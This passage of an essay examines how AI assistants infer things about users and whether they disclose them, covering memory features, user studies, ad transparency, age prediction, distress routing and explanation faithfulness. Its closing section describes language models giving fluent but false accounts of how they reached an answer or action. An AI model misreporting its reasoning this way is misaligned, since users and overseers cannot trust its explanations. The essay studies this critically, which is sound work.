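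The right-hand column matters most for an assistant like Ruth's, and it is the hardest to interpret. One example participants read was a tool that uses the inference when drafting an email for them. But the question combined an outside company with a new purpose, so the low scores could mean that people dislike an outside company having the inference or software acting on it. About half of the participants found "action-taking third parties" too abstract to distinguish from advertisers. Some of those who did see a difference wanted to approve each action before the tool took it. To learn about Ruth's case, researchers would have to ask how people feel when their own assistant's provider uses an inference to draft an email.

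The study also didn't include an assistant that took actions. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT's own records. Reading a list of inferences in a study session is also different from finding an unrequested email on the screen.

### An assistant that shows why it stayed silent

In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) let people use a proactive assistant and then inspect its decisions. Their prototype, SpotMe, takes screenshots, listens to speech and logs clicks while someone explores an online dashboard about fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, it analyzes the previous 30 seconds of activity and then stays silent, asks whether the person wants help, or helps directly.

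To choose how to act, SpotMe's language model describes what is happening, guesses what the person is trying to do, and looks for one useful contribution. It then weighs the strength of the evidence, the benefit of helping, and the harm that could come from staying silent or from an unwanted or mistaken interruption. This is much like Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities, but in words instead of numbers. In one illustration, a user says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people while the chart on his screen shows 35%. The evidence of a misreading is strong and a correction would do little harm, so SpotMe corrects him without asking.

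A panel called the Audit shows SpotMe's reasoning. Each entry lists the visual and audio input, what SpotMe inferred the user was doing, the help it considered, and why it acted or held back. The panel also includes selected occasions when SpotMe stayed silent.

Sixteen people tried SpotMe in sessions of about 90 minutes. They explored the dashboard with SpotMe's help, then opened the Audit, and then adjusted the settings. Before seeing the Audit, three people had thought that SpotMe was slow or waiting for a question when it was silent. Afterwards, one of the three described a silence as "more of, like, a calculated decision". All 16 agreed that seeing the silent decisions helped them understand how SpotMe worked, with an average rating of 6.44 out of 7.

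### What the explanations left out

All 16 participants also agreed that the explanations helped them understand why SpotMe had intervened (6.50 out of 7), and 15 found the information easy to make sense of. Yet five participants could not see how the evidence supported SpotMe's conclusion about their goal, state or need. One, who read that SpotMe had interpreted their behaviour as possible confusion, asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether it had measured the time between clicks or how calmly the cursor moved. Another said that the mouse and keyboard records showed only "the actions", and wanted to know how SpotMe interpreted them.

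Both results can be true, since a partial explanation can help. But judged by the ratings alone, the Audit would have seemed to have no serious gaps. Eiband and colleagues' diet app raised trust with empty explanations, so high helpfulness ratings don't establish that people have understood an inference. A stricter test would ask people to explain in their own words why the evidence pointed to the conclusion.

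The missing part is usually a general assumption. "You edited late and cancelled lunches, so you seem overloaded" depends on the assumption that people who do these things generally have too much work. If the assistant stated that assumption, Ruth could reply that she has always worked best at night. Without it, she can only confirm that she made the edits.

People could also understand a decision and still disagree with it. Five of the 16 disputed a decision or part of its justification. One agreed that SpotMe was right to point out a misuse of the word "rate" but did not accept all of its reasons for stepping in. Another understood that SpotMe had stayed silent because they had found what they needed, but would have liked confirmation that they were in the right place.

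Disagreeing had no effect by itself. One participant wanted to tell SpotMe, "Don't stay silent next time", but the Audit didn't allow this. Another, by contrast, complained that an earlier negative remark seemed to have made SpotMe hold back later, which they had never asked for. Khan and colleagues conclude that judging one decision and setting a rule for the future should be separate steps. If Ruth rejects a draft, the assistant could ask whether she means just this once, instead of treating the rejection as evidence about her.

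### Permission to watch and permission to act

SpotMe had separate settings for what it could perceive and how far it could go in helping. At the end of the session, participants chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven allowed SpotMe to help directly, four wanted it to ask first, and two wanted it to stay silent until they spoke to it. The other three said it depended on the situation.

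Nine people left the screen, microphone and mouse channels on, but four of them still restricted SpotMe to asking or staying silent. One wanted it to keep following along quietly so that it would already have the context when asked for help. A provider should therefore not assume that someone who lets an assistant read their calendar also wants it to write emails.

These choices are weak evidence of what people would do at home. Every session began with all channels on and direct help allowed, so some participants may have kept the defaults. SpotMe also ran on a researcher's computer, where it had no access to participants' private files. One participant did consider home use, and wanted SpotMe to ignore personal conversations if their husband came into the room.

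The Audit seems to be part of why at least one participant moved from direct help to asking first, since they could look up later what SpotMe had considered saying. Ruth might also be happier with a quieter assistant if she could check once a week what it had held back.

Two participants were wary of help that interpreted the data or suggested where to look next. One switched off all interpretation, and the other wanted such suggestions but called them a "double-edged sword" because they might create an agenda. Explaining why SpotMe made a suggestion doesn't remove this influence, since the user has already read the suggestion.

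### Legibility work

Khan and colleagues found that five of their 16 participants tried to make themselves easier for SpotMe to interpret, or expected to have to. Two changed what they did during the session. One highlighted text on purpose because "I know it looks for my clicks", and the other began asking leading questions after noticing that SpotMe responded to questions.

The other three described what they would do if a channel were off. One said that without the microphone they would have to click and scroll more deliberately, which would be "a little bit ... tiring". The other two answers are weaker evidence of a burden. One person would say anything important aloud, and the other would rather type requests than have SpotMe listen all the time, which may be more of a preference.

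Legibility work uses the same knowledge as gaming the system, but these people wanted SpotMe's inferences about them to be accurate. The work can still be a burden. Clicking, scrolling and talking are part of how someone thinks through a problem, and a person who does them for an audience may think less freely. Legibility work could also take up time the assistant was supposed to save, for example if Ruth began adding notes such as "late night, enjoying this" to her calendar.

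Khan and colleagues do not claim that the Audit caused this behaviour. Every participant saw the Audit, so there was no comparison group. The researchers had also asked participants to think aloud while SpotMe was listening, so they were already putting their thoughts into a form it could use. People may also adapt to an assistant without any official explanation. In an earlier pilot without the Audit, in which a researcher secretly played the assistant, one participant wondered whether it had responded to their voice or their cursor.

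The paper's conclusion makes the stronger claim that the study suggests inspection can induce extra effort, but the more cautious version fits the evidence better. An experiment could test this by giving the Audit to a random half of the users, without asking anyone to think aloud, and counting how often each half highlighted text or explained themselves to the assistant.

### Explaining an inference in company

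Only the researchers were present when people used SpotMe. Designers face a further difficulty when an explanation would reach other people. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) held 13 workshops with 26 people who work on AI products in the United States. Each workshop paired someone from engineering with someone from design. Each pair chose a story in which an AI system misreads a person's state of mind, then drew a four-frame storyboard of a system that reads it correctly.

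In one of the stories, three friends are planning a holiday. Two like the itinerary, Lily says nothing, and the assistant books everything. One pair designed an assistant that used Lily's medical information to infer why she was reluctant, and then suggested other plans. But the designer wondered how the assistant could explain the new plans without revealing that it had "inferred a pain state in someone". She thought it would have to give a false reason to seem transparent, and her partner agreed that it would have to hide how it had decided. She added that this would itself damage trust.

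Rather than lie, the assistant could tell Lily more than it tells her friends. It could offer the group several plans without giving a reason, and tell Lily privately that it had used her medical information. If a friend asked why the plans had changed, it could decline to say. But refusing might make the friends suspect something, so the assistant would do better to ask Lily before suggesting anything to the group.

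The practitioners generally tried to make their assistants inconspicuous. One pair turned a cooking robot into a small tablet, and another drew a home assistant as a photo frame with a view of the whole room. An inconspicuous assistant suits people who don't want a machine interrupting dinner, but they can more easily forget that it is making inferences about them. One designer worried that the travel assistant had no way to determine when to stop or what it could look at. Many pairs guarded against wrong inferences by having the system make suggestions or ask for confirmation instead of acting.

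The exercise itself may have discouraged disclosure. The storyboards had four frames, covering the original scene, the data the system collects, the inference it draws and the solution it offers. None was for telling the person what the system had inferred. Wang and colleagues also asked participants to ignore real-world constraints while designing, so the storyboards show what practitioners imagine. One participant said that the products she actually worked on took no account of users' mental states.

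### Would earlier disclosure make inferences less creepy?

In the ChatGPT study, intrusive inferences received an average comfort rating of 1.74 when they surprised people and 3.17 when they did not. These ratings suggest that a provider might raise comfort by about 1.4 points if it disclosed its inferences early enough to remove the surprise.

But the 12 expected inferences were not the same as the 23 surprising ones, and they may simply have been milder. Suppose that people rate a severe intrusion 1.5 and a mild one 3.5, whether or not they expected it. Suppose also that 20 of the 23 surprising inferences were severe, and only two of the 12 expected ones were. The averages would then be:

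- surprising: (20 × 1.5 + 3 × 3.5) / 23 ≈ 1.76
- expected: (2 × 1.5 + 10 × 3.5) / 12 ≈ 3.17

These invented figures reproduce almost the whole gap, even though surprise has no effect in them. In Monteiro and colleagues' statistical model, surprise predicted lower comfort even after adjusting for rated intrusiveness, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But the model could not adjust for everything else that differed between the inferences. Discomfort might also increase reported surprise, since people who dislike an inference may be quicker to say they never expected it. Participants gave all these ratings in a single session, so nobody knows whether the same inference would feel less creepy the next time.

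Disclosure also causes some of the surprise it is meant to prevent. The woman who read that she might be socially isolated was surprised because the tool showed her the inference. Showing it to her earlier might only have surprised her sooner. A general warning, such as "we may draw conclusions from your messages", would probably not have prepared her, because people are bad at anticipating what a model can infer. A more specific notice, such as "we estimate whether you are lonely", might have prepared her but could have been just as unwelcome.

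Even if surprise matters, removing it would solve only part of the problem. An average of 3.17 is close to the middle of the scale, far below the 4.82 for inferences that were neither intrusive nor surprising. When Monteiro and colleagues analyzed all the ratings together, surprise predicted lower comfort with use by advertisers and action-taking tools, but it did not clearly predict comfort with the platform using an inference in later conversations. Usefulness was the best predictor of comfort with the platform's use. If Ruth's assistant uses an inference only to adjust its replies, she may care more about whether the replies are good than about whether the inference surprised her.

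Studies of early disclosure in shopping and recommendation have had mixed results. Poirier, Sénécal and Léger (2025), in *Information Transparency and AI Recommender System*, found that transparency before a recommendation can backfire when it comes on its own. By contrast, the University of Florida's *Transparent Communication About Data Privacy Can Effectively Reduce the Feeling of Intrusiveness* reports on a study of shopping sites that use augmented reality to show virtual products in the customer's surroundings. That study was about telling people what data a site collects, though, and people may react differently to hearing what a site has concluded about them.

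A provider could test whether early disclosure makes users more comfortable by telling a random half of its new users which kinds of inference its assistant makes, with an example from each user's own data. A month later, it could disclose an inference to both groups and ask how comfortable they were. It would also have to count the people who had switched the feature off, because losing them could raise the average rating. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users would rate their comfort at 4 and the other 20 would rate it at 1, for an average of 3.4. If the early notice led those 20 to switch the feature off, the average among the rest would be 4. The provider could then report that early disclosure had made users more comfortable, although the remaining 80 felt no differently.

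## What deployed products show users

Advertising has the longest record of companies showing people the inferences made about them. By 2018, Facebook users could click "Why am I seeing this?" on an ad to get an explanation, and could also open a page listing the interests Facebook had assigned to them. Athanasios Andreou and colleagues audited both in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). They collected the ads and explanations that 35 volunteers saw, then targeted their own ads at the volunteers, which let them check whether Facebook's explanations matched the targeting they had chosen.

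Many of Facebook's ad explanations were incomplete. If an advertiser had selected several interests, the explanation named only one, generally the one most common among Facebook users. That tends to be the least informative choice, because an interest shared by half of all users only halves the audience, while one shared by one in 200 narrows it by a factor of 200. An advertiser could therefore target people interested in bankruptcy, add a common interest such as music, and expect Facebook to mention only music. Some explanations also suggested that the advertiser had used criteria it had never chosen.

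The interests page also left out traits that Facebook had obtained from data brokers, companies that sell information about people, even though advertisers could use those traits. Facebook has since expanded its explanations, so the audit doesn't describe what people see today. But an assistant could easily end up with a similar rule. It would tell Ruth that it had used her calendar, which nearly every user connects, but not that it had used her midnight edits.

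### What people made of their own ad profiles

In late 2018, the Pew Research Center asked 963 American adults on Facebook to open Facebook's list of their interests and answer questions about it. Its report, *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), found that 74% had not known the list existed, even though Facebook had made it available to them.

After reading their pages, 59% said the categories reflected their interests at least somewhat accurately and 27% said they did not. About half were uncomfortable that Facebook had compiled the list. Discomfort was more common among people who found the categories inaccurate (78%), but 48% of those who found them accurate were also uncomfortable, so correcting mistakes would not have satisfied everyone.

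Facebook gave 21% of users a "multicultural affinity", a label meant to show interest in content about a racial or ethnic group. Only 57% of those users considered themselves members of the group. The label could therefore mislead anyone who took it as a statement of a user's race or ethnicity, even when it correctly described what she liked to read.

Pew asked how people felt only after they had seen the page, so its survey doesn't show whether seeing it changed their minds.

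### The inference Target hid

In the best-known case of a company deliberately hiding an inference, Target used shopping records to estimate which customers were pregnant. Some parts of the story are better supported by evidence than others.

Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, told the journalist Charles Duhigg on the record that he had found about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and certain supplements, that together let him score each shopper's likelihood of being pregnant and estimate her due date. He had learned the pattern from women on Target's baby-shower registry, who were known to be pregnant.

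It is less certain that Target disguised its baby coupons, because that account came from an executive whom Duhigg did not name. Target told Duhigg that almost all his statements were inaccurate but declined to say which. The account is believable because it describes a commercial motive and a specific method, but there is very little evidence for it.

The famous Target anecdote is even weaker evidence. A man supposedly complained at a store near Minneapolis that Target was sending his teenage daughter baby coupons, then apologized a few days later because she turned out to be pregnant. Duhigg got this from an employee who said he had taken part in the conversation, and nobody has publicly confirmed it. Even if it happened, it would not show that the prediction worked, because a shop that sends baby coupons to enough households will reach some pregnant teenagers by chance, and fathers whose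 daughters are not pregnant have no reason to apologize.

### What ChatGPT shows about its memory

When OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of separate facts and mostly added to it when a user gave a strong cue such as "remember". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and selects information to use in later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which combines many conversations into a summary and revises it as time passes. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

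The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile of the user, divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. It also reports that, in OpenAI's tests, success at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 82.8% with the new one, and success at taking account of preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. OpenAI says it judges memory by whether it carries context forward, follows preferences and stays current. A profile could do well on all three measures even if the user couldn't tell which sentences came from what she told ChatGPT and which ChatGPT inferred.

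ChatGPT users can read a summary of their profile but not necessarily the full profile. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The page doesn't define "unsuitable". If the word covers sensitive conclusions, the summary may leave out the ones users would most want to check. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* put this gap in its headline.

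ChatGPT also offers a kind of evidence link. A "Sources" list may appear below a reply, pointing to a past chat, saved memory, file or email that shaped it, and users can sometimes mark a source as irrelevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not include every factor. The list also doesn't show what ChatGPT inferred from each source. If Ruth asked for help with her schedule, Sources might point her to an old chat about the report without revealing that ChatGPT had concluded she was overloaded.

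Some of the best disclosure in OpenAI's own examples is in ChatGPT's replies. When asked to plan a trip to Singapore, ChatGPT first lists the constraints it is using, including an interest in wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning, and "good but not overly social dining". The user can object to any of these before reading the itinerary. But OpenAI describes the last preference as enjoying a quiet dinner over a crowded bar, and later in the reply ChatGPT says the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". She can't tell from the reply whether she ever said that.

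### Correcting and deleting

ChatGPT users can type a correction into the summary, delete saved memories, or select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this last option reduces future references to the information but does not delete its source. A user who selects it for her divorce may want ChatGPT to stop bringing the divorce up, or to stop taking it into account. If the option only stops the mentions, the divorce could still affect replies without any visible sign.

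Removing something completely takes several steps, because the same information can be in the summary, a saved memory, a chat, a file and a connected app. Turning memory off does not delete past chats. If the user turns it on again, ChatGPT may draw new conclusions from those chats, so a deleted inference can return. Sapkota and colleagues' Tempo system avoided this by locking a user's corrections so that later updates could not change them.

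Programmer Simon Willison objected that the 2025 version of ChatGPT's memory mixed different parts of his life. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), he described asking ChatGPT for an image of his dog in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives. He then got it to print the profile it was using, which included conclusions about his habits labelled with levels of confidence. His settings page did not show these conclusions.

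For *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Axios put Willison's complaint to OpenAI, which replied that users had full control over their memories. Users could delete saved facts, but they could not easily control conclusions that the settings page didn't display. The summary introduced in 2026 improves on this, and users can now confine a project's memory to that project, which addresses part of his complaint about mixing.

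### What an agent's approval request reveals

Dots, the always-on agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, are much closer to Ruth's assistant. Each has its own cloud computer and can keep working between conversations. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks while the user is away. Their access during this research is read-only, which stops them from changing anything but doesn't limit what they can infer from a calendar or an inbox.

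Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that OpenAI's dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presents permissions, action review and approvals as ways for users to stay in control. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes Custom Rules for setting preferences and a separate check before a dot acts.

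An approval request shows the user what the agent wants to do, which is sometimes enough to reveal the inference behind it. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, repeats OpenAI's story of an early tester whose dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he approved. The invoice made the reasoning obvious, and he could easily check whether he had already sent one. Ruth, by contrast, could approve or reject an email asking for more time without learning that the assistant thinks she is overloaded, and the assistant would still hold that inference the following week.

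Some features display only an inference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "composer predictions", introduced in October for its coding tool, which guess the user's next message and place it in the text box. The user can accept the guess, edit it or type something else, and accepting it doesn't send it. Since the guess is about what she wants to say, she is the best judge of whether it is right. By contrast, a dot can now text its owner updates that "may be relevant", and the notes do not state that it will explain why it chose them.

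The notes also describe a safeguard for agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. If monitoring suggests that an agent has misinterpreted an instruction, ChatGPT may pause the conversation so the user can decide how to proceed. This gives the user a chance to correct any misunderstanding before it does damage.

### How the main assistants compare

Google brought Gemini closer to a general user model in January 2026 with Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google said that Gemini would try to refer to the sources it used, and that users could ask for them if it didn't. It also warned that Gemini could make mistaken inferences. For example, hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might suggest that a man loves golf when he goes because he loves his son. He could correct this by telling Gemini that he doesn't like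 golf, but only if he finds out about the mistake, perhaps from an unwanted suggestion.

Anthropic's memory feature for Claude, introduced in 2025, produces a summary that users can read and edit, and keeps separate memories for separate projects. Meta gave its Meta AI assistant a memory the same year. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with the assistant to choose which ads and posts people see in most countries. Meta's example was that someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. It excluded topics such as health, religion and politics, but did not let people who used the assistant opt out.

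The table is based on OpenAI's help page and release notes, and on the other companies' launch descriptions of these features. Meta AI's memory predates Muse, the agent that competes with Dots. A product marked "None described" may still have the feature.

| | OpenAI: ChatGPT and Dots, autumn 2026 | Google: Gemini, January 2026 | Anthropic: Claude, 2025 | Meta: Meta AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
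| Stored memories | A summary that may be incomplete | Saved preferences | A readable summary | Saved details |
| Inferences | Mixed with facts in the summary | No separate list described | Mixed with facts in the summary | No separate list described |
| Evidence links | Some sources below replies | Gemini tries to refer to its sources | Searches of past chats are visible | None described |
| Reason for a proactive action | Approval requests, with no promised reason | None described | None described | None described |
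| Decision not to act | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Editing | Correct, delete or stop mentions | Correct in conversation | Edit the summary or tell Claude | Delete |

The companies show users the most about memories, which are the easiest to show and which users can check against what they said, and the least about decisions not to act. The SpotMe prototype went further than any of these products by letting users read why it had stayed silent.

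### What audits of memory have found

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed independent audit of what ChatGPT stores. The researchers studied 80 people who used their European right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. They found 2,050 saved memories, belonging to 65 of the 80.

Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message in which the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they could have missed requests phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall result.

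GPT-4o classified 28% of memories as containing personal data, such as names, and 7% as containing data in categories the law specially protects. Health information was the most common of these, appearing in the memories of 35% of participants. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on this question. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. According to its current help page, sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it.

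GPT-4o also classified 52% of memories as psychological, and its agreement with the annotators was much better here (93%). One memory recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. But most of these memories concerned desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. If a user tells ChatGPT that he wants to change jobs, ChatGPT can record that without inferring anything. The 52% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT inferred half of its memories.

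A better measure is the researchers' test of whether each memory followed from what the user had written. GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as direct statements, paraphrases or summaries of the user's words, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. So up to 23% of the memories, about 470, went beyond what users had said, though some of the unsupported ones may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't see. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after someone asked for bands like Nirvana.

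Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in users' text. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from checking how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's record, and a long record will contain most common words. The overlap was 47% when memories were compared only with the message that triggered them. The full record also included memories ChatGPT had saved earlier. If ChatGPT wrongly saved "User likes Nirvana" in March and again in June, the second memory would look well grounded because it matched the first.

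This audit covered individually saved memories, which users could read in their settings. It is weaker evidence about the synthesized profile that came later, where there is more room for interpretation.

Another kind of audit tests whether a model uses memories in the wrong context. In *CIMemories* (2025), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 personal details each, then asked them to write messages for which some of the details were inappropriate. As the number of tasks rose from one to 40, the share of inappropriate details that GPT-5 had leaked at least once grew from 0.1% to 9.6%. An assistant can therefore seem discreet in any one message and still reveal a lot over months of use. A list of stored memories would not show Ruth which ones the assistant had already revealed to her client.

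### Disclosures that persist

The people who benefit most from an assistant's memory can also be those for whom a leak would matter most. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of them experienced users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A blind person who has told an assistant once that she uses a screen reader doesn't have to explain it again. But the assistant can also bring it up where it isn't relevant, such as when she is planning dinner or asking a question for somebody else. The interviewer, who is disabled herself, found that an assistant had inserted a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails.

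Participants tended to disclose a need rather than a diagnosis. For example, someone might ask for wheelchair-accessible date ideas without naming a condition. This limits the disclosure to what the task requires, but it offers little protection if the assistant infers the condition anyway. A page that showed only what the user had said would not reveal that inference.

Taheri and colleagues found that participants thought about two recipients: an assistant that would not judge them and a company that would keep their data. Some said more to an assistant than to people and others said less, depending on which recipient they had in mind. Participants wanted control over where their information could be used, where it came from, how long the company kept it and who could see it. They were less keen on deciding message by message, and four of the eight who discussed a switch for each message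 didn't want one.

Twelve interviews cannot show how common these experiences are. The interviewer sometimes described her own experiences, which may have made participants more candid but could also have influenced their answers. Still, these participants had practical reasons for wanting to know where information came from, which is what evidence links would show them.

Dash and colleagues offer a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In their tests, more than 94% of the rewritten messages kept the information from being linked to the user. But users have to do the work, and an assistant that treats the question as general may give less useful advice.

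### When ChatGPT decides that someone is a teenager

ChatGPT restricts content for some users based on an inference about their age. OpenAI began introducing this age prediction in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, how the person uses it, and any age they have stated. If the system classifies the user as probably a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play.

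OpenAI publishes these general signals but does not tell individual users which ones counted against them. Users can check in their settings whether the restrictions apply, and an adult can have them removed by submitting a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. This resembles the partial disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend, but adds an appeal.

When ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a minor, an appeal replaces the inference about her age without examining how the system reached it. She doesn't have to explain why she uses ChatGPT after school hours, but she has to give up more personal information because the system made a mistake. Some adults complained that ChatGPT had treated them like children, and others objected to showing identification. The objection to showing identification is reasonable, since in October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that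 a breach at a contractor may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2025 that ChatGPT would treat people as under 18 when in doubt, and that asking adults for identification was a privacy compromise worth making. He may be right, given the harm some content can do to children. But OpenAI has chosen a design that will mistake some adults for minors, so it should tell them promptly when it restricts their accounts, without waiting for them to look in the settings.

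### Routing and alerts for people in distress

In September 2025, some ChatGPT users noticed that it switched away from the model they had chosen when they wrote about emotional subjects. Many were paying for access to GPT-4o and complained that OpenAI was overriding their choice without telling them. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, said the company was testing a system that sent sensitive messages to models better suited to them. He said the system routed each message separately and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

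OpenAI accepted a duty to answer users who asked about a switch, but not a duty to volunteer the information. This works poorly here because users had to suspect a switch before they could ask about it. A user who was told the model's name still wasn't told that the system had inferred she might be in distress. If that inference was wrong because she was writing a sad short story, she had no formal way to appeal it.

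In September 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically moving paying users to a slower reasoning model for difficult questions, but said ChatGPT could still switch models for safety purposes. OpenAI also allows limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations regardless of a user's personalization settings, so users can't fully opt out by turning off memory.

The consequences are greater when an inference reaches another person. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) tells parents they may get a notification if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's chats. Parents do not otherwise see the conversations, and OpenAI says it shares only what they or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose someone for the company to alert, so adults who use it at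 least know beforehand that such an inference is possible.

Mistakes are hard to avoid because signs of suicidal intent are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag about 1.08 million people correctly and 0.8 million by mistake, so more than two in five flags would be wrong. Human reviewers can filter out these mistakes before anyone contacts a parent, but a system that switches models within seconds acts too quickly for review.

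People have also complained that OpenAI did too little. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody had intervened. If that is correct, the systems had made the inference, but the company failed by deciding not to act on it, and neither Adam nor his parents could see that decision.

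Anthropic's approach is more visible. *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) describes a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and displays a banner with sources of help. A novelist writing about suicide might find the banner irrelevant, but she can see that something triggered it, and she can ignore it. Showing a banner by mistake also does less harm than mistakenly switching the user to another model or calling a relative, because a banner is a weaker intervention.

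### What users want and which controls they use

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) analysed published and leaked system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, and then surveyed 109 people. Participants overwhelmingly wanted transparency about the prompts. They prioritised privacy and freedom from bias, and their idea of meaningful control depended on which part of the chatbot's behaviour was at issue.

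A system prompt can contain the rule for acting on an inference, and a list of memories would not show users that rule. A company can also change the prompt quickly. Neumann and colleagues describe xAI adding and removing instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in one week of July 2025. If a provider edited the prompt so that Ruth's assistant offered help whenever it saw a slight sign of stress, she would get drafts more often even though her user model stayed the same.

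The survey is good evidence that people like the idea of transparency, but it doesn't show how many would read a system prompt, which takes more effort than saying yes to a researcher. In a 2023 Pew survey, 56% of American adults said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them.

Whether people prefer an AI also depends on how it handles their data. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 American Foundation for the Blind survey in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI to a human reader for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images. A general question about trusting AI with private documents would not have revealed this difference.

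Low use of privacy controls doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care, though companies can read it that way. Most of the Facebook users who had never opened their interests page didn't know it existed. Other people may have found a control too tedious, or looked once and seen nothing wrong. Even a valuable edit button might get little use if the assistant's memories are accurate.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to ChatGPT's Health feature so that ChatGPT can use connected health data when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip repeated permission requests. Sensitive actions, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner, still require permission.

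That is better evidence than a survey about hypothetical wishes, and it fits the finding that some disabled users didn't want a switch for every message. But people can tire of repeated requests and still want to know how ChatGPT uses their data. The new default also applies to people who would have been among the other 30% or so, who now have to find the setting if they want to be asked again. OpenAI could have asked each new user once, when they connected their records, and saved the answer.

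## Whether the disclosed inference is the one that drove the action

If Ruth's assistant went further than any of these products and wrote "I drafted this because you seem overloaded" beside the email, she could be overloaded without that being the reason for the draft. The assistant might offer to move any deadline less than three days away, whoever the user is. Correcting "overloaded" in her user model would then not stop the drafts. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason actually caused the action. Providers can deliberately undermine it by choosing persuasive explanations, but a language model can also give a false reason without anyone intending it to.

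### How a reason can be fluent and false

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When Ruth asks why the draft appeared, the model writes a new passage that fits the conversation and resembles explanations in its training data. It doesn't look up the calculations that led to the draft, because it has no written record of them.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined two calculations, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. The sum was right and the method was familiar, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study similarly gave plausible explanations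 that didn't match how they had chosen.

Some assistants, including Coco, write a rationale before they decide. This is an improvement because the model reads its own rationale and the decision can depend on it. But the model has also read the calendar and the edit history, and it may rely on something in them that the rationale leaves out.

A memory page shows only what the system has stored, but a language model also draws new conclusions from whatever it reads in each conversation. Ruth's page might contain nothing about her workload, even though the model infers that she is overloaded every time it reads her edit history.

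These fresh inferences can change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked a model's internal estimate of the user's age group. When a different person took over the conversation without saying so, the estimate usually shifted to match the new user within one or two turns, and fastest when that user was an adolescent. If Ruth's teenage son borrowed her laptop, the assistant might soon treat the user as a teenager while the profile still described a project manager.

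A model may base its inference on evidence the user didn't type. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan et al., 2026) points out that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads. A model can sometimes recognise a well-known person from an email address alone and recall their work.

### A causal test

A developer can test whether an inference caused an action by changing only the inference and seeing whether the action changes. Language models usually respond with some randomness, so she has to run each version many times.

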